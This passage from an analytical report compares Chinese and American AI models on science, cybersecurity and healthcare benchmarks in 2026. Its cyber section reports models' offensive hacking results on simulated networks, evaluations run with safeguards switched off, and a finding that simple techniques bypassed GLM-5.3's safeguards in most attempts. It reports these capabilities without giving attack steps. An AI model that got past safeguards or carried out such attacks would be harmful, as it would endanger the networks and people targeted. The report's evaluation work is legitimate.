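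OpenAI's AI refuted this in work the company released on 26 October, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published its own refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Because two American companies solved the same famous problem almost simultaneously, a lucky accident is unlikely.

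Discoveries in biology are harder to judge. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. A former University of Copenhagen researcher told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. The finding is much weaker evidence of scientific ability than a proof that a computer can check line by line.

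In mathematics, the best-known Chinese results come from competitions. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents an open-weight model that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached that standard four months earlier. The result is impressive for a model that anyone can download, but olympiad problems have known solutions, and students solve them in a few hours. If a Chinese model settled an open problem as important as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that would be much better evidence of parity than any score in this section.

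### Specialised scientific models

China's record looks stronger in scientific models that are not language models. In weather forecasting, a team at the Chinese company Huawei was among the first to show that AI could beat conventional methods. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes Pangu-Weather, a model trained on 39 years of weather data. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the leading European forecasting centre's conventional system, and were produced thousands of times faster.

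Google DeepMind's rival model, GraphCast, appeared in Science four months after Pangu-Weather appeared in Nature. GraphCast was more accurate on almost every measure that both papers reported. The two teams were close enough that the order of publication matters little.

Some of the best work in materials science has been done jointly by American and Chinese institutions. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) used machine learning to simulate 100 million atoms with nearly the accuracy of quantum-mechanical calculations, and won the Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing. In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models set the standard for predicting the shapes of proteins. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, built Protenix, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3. Companies can use Protenix commercially, while Google DeepMind restricts AlphaFold 3's weights to non-commercial research.

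A specialised model needs good data and researchers who know the field well, but far less computing power than a frontier language model. US chip restrictions are therefore less of an obstacle, and a Chinese laboratory can lead in weather forecasting or materials science while Chinese language models trail. For the same reason, Pangu-Weather's success is poor evidence about whether the next Kimi or DeepSeek model will match GPT at general scientific work.

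### What open weights offer scientists

A weaker model can be more useful if scientists can run it themselves. A hospital or company may not be allowed to send its data to an outside service. A research group can train an open-weight model further on its own measurements and keep the exact version it used so that others can repeat the work. A closed model can become unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did for almost three weeks in June.

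Among open-weight models, Chinese ones are clearly ahead in science. Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on both Terminal-Bench-Science and the hard part of CritPt v2. Now that its weights are available, K3.1 Pro may be the best choice for a group that must run its own model, however far ahead the closed American models are.

Kimi K3's large size might limit its uptake, according to Nature's *Does China’s latest AI model finally equal US rivals?* (2026), a July article on what scientists thought of the model. Just loading its 1.56 terabytes of files requires 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and few university departments have that much hardware to spare. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has a fifth as many parameters and would fit on four or five such chips if DeepSeek stored them as compactly, but it scored only 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science in October.

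A group without the hardware can rent access to Kimi K3 from any of the 11 providers that Artificial Analysis lists, but it must again send its data off-site. The main advantage would then be price, and a low price per word doesn't always mean a low cost per result. The next table divides Snorkel AI's reported cost of running Terminal-Bench-Science by the number of successful attempts, assuming that the cost covers all 210 attempts.

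| Model | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16% | $386 | $12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | $4,997 | $35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63% | $4,874 | $37 |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | $1,520 | $101 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | $2,730 | $161 |

Kimi K3 cost less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra to run, but almost three times as much per success because it failed so often. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was much cheaper than either, but the tasks it completed were probably the easier ones, and retrying doesn't help with a task it can't do at all.

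The benchmark also checks answers automatically, while scientists usually have to check them by hand. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs more than six attempts for each success, and GPT-6 Astra needs about one and a half. If checking an attempt takes more than about $5 of someone's time, a few minutes' work, GPT-6 Astra is cheaper overall. DeepSeek's lower price therefore matters mainly where a program can check the results, such as formal proofs or simulations that must match known data.

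## Comparing the models in cybersecurity

The best Chinese models can break into computer systems about as well as the best American ones could four to seven months earlier. Kimi K3's scores were far behind in July, but by December its successor, K3.1 Pro, had matched Claude Mythos 5, the restricted American model from June, on simulated networks. By then, however, OpenAI had newer models that could break into a network that neither of these could. Chinese models may be closer in defensive work, such as finding flaws so they can be fixed, although most of the evidence for this comes from the models' makers.

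### The joint test of Kimi K3

Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the model came out. One test covered writing exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into an attack, and the other covered attacking a company network.

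The exploit test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each built on a real flaw found since 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for how far it gets in exploiting each flaw. According to TechInformed, the scoring scale covers 16 capabilities, and the most severe is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

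The network test, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network of about 20 machines on four subnetworks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

The table combines the institutes' results with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

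| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | – | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

If all 16 capabilities count equally, Kimi K3 reached about five on a typical flaw and the leading models about 12. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41 flaws. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since a model that could achieve it on one flaw in ten would have about a 1% chance of failing on all 41.

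Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, which are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The true rate could be between below 1% and about 45%. The average step reached is more informative. Since one run reached step 32, the other nine must have stopped at around step 15 on average.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, but it solved none of the tasks in a harder set that requires new research on real systems. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 has most of the basic knowledge and mainly lacks the reliability to complete a long operation. Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones support this, since it completed every step once but usually stopped about halfway.

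### What the joint test leaves uncertain

The institutes called their assessment preliminary, and they ran only a selection of their tests because of Kimi K3's hosting arrangements. CAISI also estimated overall cyber ability with a method like item response theory. Kimi K3's estimate has a wider margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates draw on more tasks and more kinds of security work. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern the same piece of software, and a model could be unusually good or bad with that software.

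The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, as they did in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, so the 44-point gap on ExploitBench may overstate the difference ordinary customers would see. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-run company. It has a deliberately built route through the network, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. These conditions help every model, so they probably affect the ranking less than they affect how well a completed attack predicts success against a real company. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

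### From six to ten months to four to seven

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far open-weight models lag in hacking by matching each one with an earlier closed model that did about equally well. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2, from June 2026.

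The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst could manage to those that require more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. The upper figure comes from simulated networks. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network comparison less because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

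AISI also applies the four-to-seven-month range to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it fits that model less well. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a leader in hacking. The range therefore describes the best Chinese open-weight model of the time, and others were further behind.

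GLM-5.2 had matched the level American models had reached by February 2026, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

### How 44 points can be six months

When a field is moving fast, scores in the middle of a test's range can rise by 44 percentage points in a few months, so a gap of that size may not take years to close.

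CAISI's scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, allows a rough conversion of the ExploitBench gap into months. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, or odds of 0.47, and the leaders scored 76.2%, or odds of 3.2. The leaders' odds are 6.7 times as high, a gap of about 330 points. In CAISI's spring evaluation, a 460-point gap corresponded to about eight months, so the best American models had been improving by nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, a 330-point gap amounts to just under six months.

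This estimate falls within AISI's range, but it is only a rough check. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so its scores are not exactly probabilities of success, and the rate of improvement used here is for general ability. If American models were improving faster than that at hacking, the same gap would equal fewer months.

In the spring, GPT-5.5 completed two of its ten attacks in The Last Ones, according to Digital Today, and AISI regarded the model as a leap forward. By July, the best American models completed six or seven out of ten. Kimi K3 completed one in ten, which was far below those models but close to the result of GPT-5.5, a leading model in April.

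### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. It had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, having it practise on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The difference is too small to matter much. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench is more important because it is over twice GLM-5.2's. Among the models Z.ai tested, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ExploitBench.

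These are Z.ai's own figures, but outside testers also found a large improvement:

- Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Irregular saw the model complete three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, its best result for an openly available model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. The model still trailed the leaders.
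- Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 came near Mythos Preview in exploit tests, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

Anthropic has some interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, because it competes with Z.ai and has argued that strong hacking models need restrictions. But a company doesn't usually gain from saying that a free model is nearly as good as the one it sells. GLM-5.3 came out only about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

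The lag is longer on a broader measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a security version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Both findings can be right, because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for the kind of work on which it came closest. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

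### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

The most recent government test of a Chinese model answers much of AISI's question from July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, dated 8 December 2026, compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

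*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten runs, and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 came close but failed. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, Zero Energy. Ten runs each are too few to tell which model is better, and even results of three and seven would not have been statistically significant. The results support calling the models comparable, which is only slightly weaker than the headline's claim that K3.1 Pro "matches" Mythos 5.

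Rob Lee forecast that a Chinese open-weight model would be on par with Mythos by the end of 2026. This looked doubtful after Kimi K3's results in July, but a Chinese open-weight model matched Mythos on AISI's networks three weeks before the end of the year. The results could still be different for exploit writing and other security work.

The best American models had improved by then. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's newer models attacked Zero Energy, whose designers planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had been OpenAI's leading model in July, about four months earlier.

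Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons to interpret this cautiously. OpenAI's models also ran with their safeguards off, the network had no security team, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the models were strikingly consistent, and no Chinese model has yet shown similar consistency.

The table puts these backward-looking lags together.

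| Chinese model | Kind of test | Western level it reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Security index | Closed frontier of the time | 6 to 7 months |
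| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 4 to 5 months |

On simulated networks, the best Chinese model's lag seems to have fallen from almost seven months to four or five. This could be noise, because there were so few runs and the networks differed, and AISI says only that the gap has "broadly held". It is clearer that Chinese laboratories followed the jump that American ones made in April. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

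### Moonshot's reduction of exploit writing

K3.1 Pro's results are more impressive because Moonshot says it deliberately made the model worse at hacking. The company reported that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with more training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It says it removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

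Moonshot then compared two versions on its own test, which requires working exploits of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

Maier calls this reduction modest, which seems right because the model still solves most tasks, even though its failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The difference is about 140 points on CAISI's scale, or roughly two and a half months of progress at the pace leading models were improving in the spring. If the difference were the same on other tests, Moonshot's unreleased version would be two or three months closer to the American leaders than the released one.

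Nobody outside Moonshot can check these figures, because the test and the version of the model without the reduction are both private. The company had a reason to report a reduction, since governments were worried about open-weight models that can hack. But if it had invented the figures, it would probably have chosen a larger reduction and a final score lower than 81%.

Moonshot says it doesn't want its open weights to advance the state of the art in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 can't confirm that K3.1 Pro is behind such models, because Mythos 5 was never available to the general public. Someone with the weights and suitable security data could presumably restore at least some of the hacking ability that K3.1 Pro lost.

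Within about ten weeks of each other, Z.ai added security practice to its training and Moonshot removed it. A Chinese model's score in cybersecurity therefore depends partly on what its maker wants it to do. Another possible reason for Kimi K3's weak result in July, The Decoder suggests, is distillation from Claude models that refuse to answer questions about hacking.

### What matching means when access differs

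American companies mostly limit who can use a model's hacking ability, while Moonshot limited the ability itself. Whether Chinese models match American ones therefore depends on who is using them.

Safeguards hardly matter to a laboratory or government with full access to a model, so the fairest comparison would be between each side's strongest version with nothing removed or blocked. AISI's tests come close to this for the American models but not for Moonshot's, because AISI presumably tested the reduced version of K3.1 Pro. The results may therefore slightly overstate the American lead, although including unreleased American models would increase it.

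For an anonymous user, a Chinese model may already be the stronger hacking tool. GPT-6.2 Astra is much more capable, but that is of little use to someone OpenAI's safeguards reliably stop. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI didn't need to trick or modify it. A successful attack cost about $42 on average, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on the protected Claude models.

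Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable security models, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended when it released the weights. An approved American company can therefore use a better security model than any Chinese one. A foreign company may not be able to, because, according to Martin, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from Mythos.

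The cybersecurity forecast question compares the products as sold, so both kinds of limit count. Moonshot's reduction probably matters less on the Cyber Index than on ExploitBench, because the index measures defence and Moonshot measured the reduction on writing exploits.

### Finding and fixing flaws

K3.1 Pro's large gain on the Cyber Index and GLM-5.3's result on CyberGym suggest that Chinese models have improved at defence about as quickly as at attack. This is unsurprising, because defence and attack both begin with finding a flaw.

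Z.ai has also reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, including operating system kernels and browser engines. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. SC Media says that 1,097 of the vulnerabilities were of medium to high severity, while Axios describes a similar number as high or critical. The milder description is safer to rely on. Chinese universities and security companies took part in the work, so the total combines what experts and the model found.

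Fasano and colleagues report that defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The two efforts searched different software, with different numbers of people and amounts of time, so their totals don't show that Mythos is four times better. The totals also don't show how many flaws were repaired. A repair has to remove the flaw without breaking the program, and K3.1 Pro's weak result on FrontierCode 2.0, which scores code by maintainers' standards, is a reason to doubt how well it would do this.

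Defenders have reasons to use Chinese models anyway. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

The Chinese models are also much cheaper. AISI compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A company that wants to check millions of lines of old code for common mistakes could reasonably choose the cheaper model, though it would still need a stronger one for the hardest flaws. Attackers can use the cheaper models just as easily.

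## Comparing the models in healthcare

On medical tests, the best Chinese models are closer to the best Western ones than they are in scientific research. In the autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about eight points behind GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, the test that will be used to resolve the healthcare forecast, and roughly level with Gemini 4 Argon. There is too little data to estimate how many months the gap with GPT-6 Astra represents. Chinese models do much worse on questions of safety and ethics. Chinese hospitals are adopting AI quickly, but there is little evidence from either country that today's models make patients healthier.

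### From exam questions to checklists

Researchers first tested medical models on licensing exams, because a computer can mark multiple-choice answers. The best models now answer nearly every question correctly, and OpenEvidence's model has a perfect score on MedQA. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 general models on medical work, tried three tests of medical knowledge, including one built from doctors' board exams. It dropped all three because the top three models each scored at least 85%.

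OpenAI's HealthBench grades free-text answers instead. It has 5,000 health conversations, most of them written by AI models, and 262 physicians wrote the grading criteria. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), and a grading model checks which ones the answer meets.

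In an invented example, a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight since this morning and asks which antacid to take. The model tells him to get emergency help if the feeling continues, and explains in simple words that heart pain can feel like indigestion. It also tells him that if an antacid helps, his heart is fine.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency help if the feeling continues | +10 | Yes |
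| Asks about breathlessness, sweating or pain in the arm | +6 | No |
| Explains that heart pain can feel like indigestion | +4 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Says that relief from an antacid rules out a heart problem | −8 | Yes |

The answer gains 17 points and loses 8, so it scores 9 of a possible 23, or 39%. Without the last sentence it would have scored 74%. The penalty is heavy, but a reply that could persuade a man having a heart attack to stay at home still gets more than a third of the marks. *ClinConsensus* is stricter, because an answer must meet enough of its 30 criteria to pass a threshold.

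HealthBench used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade answers. The model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, so automatic grading is less of a weakness than it might seem.

HealthBench Professional uses questions that clinicians ask about their own work. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so the scoring corrects for length. OpenAI made the test and released it together with a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The company said that its own model, GPT-5.4, had beaten doctors on the test, even when the doctors had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

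### Scores from the same tester

Artificial Analysis gives Kimi K3 54.7% on HealthBench and 53.2% on HealthBench Professional. The HealthBench score is of very little use for ranking it against other models. *InclusionMed* ran HealthBench on eight models, from GPT-6 Astra down to the small Qwen3.8 27B, and their scores had a standard deviation of no more than four points, so it dropped that test too.

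*InclusionMed* kept HealthBench Professional and four other tests. One of them, PhysicianBench, has 100 cases in which a model uses a simulated patient record system to look up information, carry out the doctor's instructions and document what it did. The model must pass every check to complete a case. The table covers the main Chinese models and their strongest Western rivals.

| Model | HealthBench Professional (estimate) | PhysicianBench | Average of all five tests |
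|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 46 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 61 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 | 62 | 49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 55 | 59 | 49 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48 | 55 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 33 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 38 | 53 | 40 |

The estimates in the first column are weighted averages of each model's published scores for different kinds of work. The weights come from the paper's task counts, which imply that nearly half of the conversations concern treatment and about two-fifths concern research and teaching. The true scores could be a point or two higher or lower.

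The best Chinese model depends on the medical task. K3.1 Pro is the strongest in conversation, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 14 points higher on patient records. DeepSeek's model completed seven fewer cases than Fable 5.1, which could easily be chance with only 100 cases. K3.1 Pro struggled with both medical judgement and the software. It failed 19% of the clinical reasoning checks, the most of the ten highest-ranked models, while Fable 5.1 failed 10%.

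K3.1 Pro scored eight points below GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional. That gap is larger than the margin of error and the five points allowed for a match in the forecast question. But the grader, GPT-5.4, is also from OpenAI, and K3.1 Pro was only about five points behind Opus 5.5. Using another company's model as the grader could therefore change the answer to the forecast question.

The results from Artificial Analysis, which will settle that question, may also differ somewhat from the estimates in the table. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 a score about five points higher, presumably because it ran or scored the test differently. Neither tester's figures here include Qwen4-Max or the American models released in November.

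Claude models took the top three places in Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* in late October, though two of them were Opus 5.5 at different effort settings. The index includes general office work, so it is a weaker guide than HealthBench Professional.

### A small gap of unknown length

The Western lead is much smaller in healthcare than in science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the leader's odds of success were 3.3 times K3.1 Pro's. The equivalent ratio is about 1.4 on HealthBench Professional, and 1.3 between the best Western and Chinese models on PhysicianBench. The HealthBench Professional figure is rough, because a checklist score isn't a chance of success.

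The lag in time may be no shorter, though, because much weaker models also score close to the leaders. *InclusionMed* calculates a reasoning score by averaging results on HealthBench Professional and a test of 312 difficult diagnoses. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.7 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's best model, scored 49.7. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, two of OpenAI's cheapest models, both scored 48.9, although they cost less than an eighth as much per word as K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro's score is therefore weak evidence that it is nearly level with the American frontier.

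*InclusionMed* didn't test any older flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so its results can't be used to estimate the gap in months, as was done for cybersecurity. The cases in the diagnosis test come from reports in the New England Journal of Medicine, so some models may have been trained on the answers.

Moonshot's models improved modestly on healthcare benchmarks between July and October. K3.1 Pro gained about seven points over Kimi K3 on HealthBench Professional and eight on PhysicianBench, far less than its 54-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

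### Safety and missing information

American and Chinese models differ most clearly on the safety and ethics questions in HealthBench Professional. The American models GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 scored 62.5 and 58.9. Four Chinese models had the lowest scores among the ten highest-ranked models: K3.1 Pro (36.4), Kimi K3 (27.6), Qwen3.8 Max (23.3) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (21.0).

Safety filters, rather than bad advice, may explain some of this. A model got no marks for a question that its company's safety system still blocked after ten retries. Filters could also explain the low scores in psychiatry, where conversations may mention suicide or drugs. K3.1 Pro scored 43.3 there, and Fable 5.1, an American model from a line with strict safety filters, scored 45.4. A blocked answer is useless to a doctor but less dangerous than a wrong one, so a hospital would want to know which it was getting.

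Filters seem less likely to explain the whole gap, because the Chinese models also did worse on individual safety criteria across all topics. K3.1 Pro met 68% of the medical safety criteria by weight, compared with 82% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap was smaller on medical accuracy, where K3.1 Pro scored 71% and Opus 5.5 scored 77%. K3.1 Pro seems to be nearly as accurate as its rivals on medicine but worse at warning about risks.

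Most models from both countries did worst on criteria about gathering missing information, such as asking whether a patient takes other medicines. GPT-6 Astra met 74% of these criteria, K3.1 Pro 65% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 55%. K3.1 Pro scored 78.3 for communicating with patients, about the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and higher than both Claude models. This is weak evidence because the category has at most 32 conversations.

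### China's specialised medical models

Medical models from the Chinese company Baichuan have beaten well-known Western models on HealthBench. Baichuan-M2, which has only 32 billion parameters, scored 60.1, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 59.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Overall*. Wizwand's *Medical Reasoning on HealthBench* lists the newer Baichuan-M3 at 66.2 in February 2026 and GPT-5.2 at 63.3. Wizwand collects published results, and these probably come from Baichuan's own papers.

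A three-point lead is too small to rely on when different companies ran the tests. OpenAI reported a score of 67.2 for GPT-5, which is older than GPT-5.2 and should be no better. Baichuan-M3 is either three points ahead or one point behind, depending on which of the two OpenAI results it is compared with.

High scores on HealthBench are also fairly easy to train for. Wizwand lists a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters that scored 52.9 after training with checklists of this kind, while an ordinary Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters scored 50. The small model's higher score presumably comes from training on what graders reward, since it is very unlikely to contain more medical knowledge than a model almost 60 times its size. Something similar may have happened with Baichuan-M3, since a second version on Wizwand's list, which Baichuan trained with extra attention to facts, scored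 about a point lower.

Specialised training may well make a model more useful to doctors. But *InclusionMed* tested only general models, so its results can't show whether Baichuan's lead would hold against current Western flagship models on harder tests.

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, runs a health app called Ant Afu. Xinhua reports how many people use the app but not how accurate it is. Ant also has an interest in how people measure medical AI, since more than 20 of its staff contributed to *InclusionMed*. The paper's results show little sign of bias towards China. American models took the first five places, and Ant's own models weren't in the comparison.

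### Tests in Chinese and in English

Medical tests in English could underrate Chinese models. About 93% of the tasks in *InclusionMed* are in English, and of the 338 tasks with an identifiable country, 318 are set in the United States. Doctors in China work with different drugs, guidelines and insurance rules.

*ClinConsensus* is closer to that doctor's work. It has 2,500 anonymized cases from real Chinese practice, about 60% of them written for professionals. Running the same current models on this test and on HealthBench Professional would show whether the ranking changes with the language. Until someone does, whether Chinese models lead in Chinese medical practice remains an open question.

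One result suggests that unfamiliarity with American healthcare isn't the main problem. CHI-Bench, another of *InclusionMed*'s five tests, has 75 cases of American healthcare administration, such as deciding whether an insurer should approve a treatment. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed 24.0% of them, one case fewer than the leaders, Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1, which completed 25.3%.

### Use in hospitals and clinics

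Ant Afu operates in more than 40 Chinese cities and had served over 5 million residents by mid-August, according to Xinhua. That is about 0.4% of China's population. Tens of thousands of doctors in local clinics use Ant Afu.

Hospitals have also built their own systems. Doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai developed Med-Go, which looks up a patient's history and makes suggestions during the consultation. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports that 46 community health centres in Shanghai and more than 30 hospitals elsewhere have it. *哪些“AI医生”已上岗？* (2026), from the overseas edition of the People's Daily (人民日报海外版), describes county hospitals that use specialist systems from leading hospitals every day.

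It is harder to find out how many hospitals use DeepSeek or other general models. *超百家医院完成AI大模型本地化部署* (新浪乐迷公社, 2026) counts more than 100 Chinese hospitals with a large model installed on their own computers, but its author, an anonymous blogger, admits the count is incomplete. *“AI医生”已进入医院，能替代医生吗？* (羊城派, 2026) mentions hospitals in Guangdong that have adopted DeepSeek. China has tens of thousands of hospitals, so even several hundred would be a small share.

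OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Clinicians free to verified doctors, pharmacists and some nurses in the United States. It isn't clear that China is ahead in deployment, because nobody counts use in the same way in both countries. For example, the number of residents who have opened an app once isn't comparable with the number of doctors who consult a chatbot every day.

China could be ahead in deployment even with weaker models, because much of the work in healthcare doesn't need the best one. West China Hospital in Chengdu says an AI system wrote more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours, which works out to about 16 minutes per record. Writing up a consultation is much easier than diagnosing a rare disease, and a model that does it reliably is useful even if a Western one is better.

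Open weights also help hospitals keep patients' data in-house, but Chinese models' price advantage is less consistent. In *InclusionMed*, Kimi K3 cost about 24 times as much per task as GPT-5.6 Luna and scored only one point higher overall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the only Chinese model that no rival beat on both price and score.

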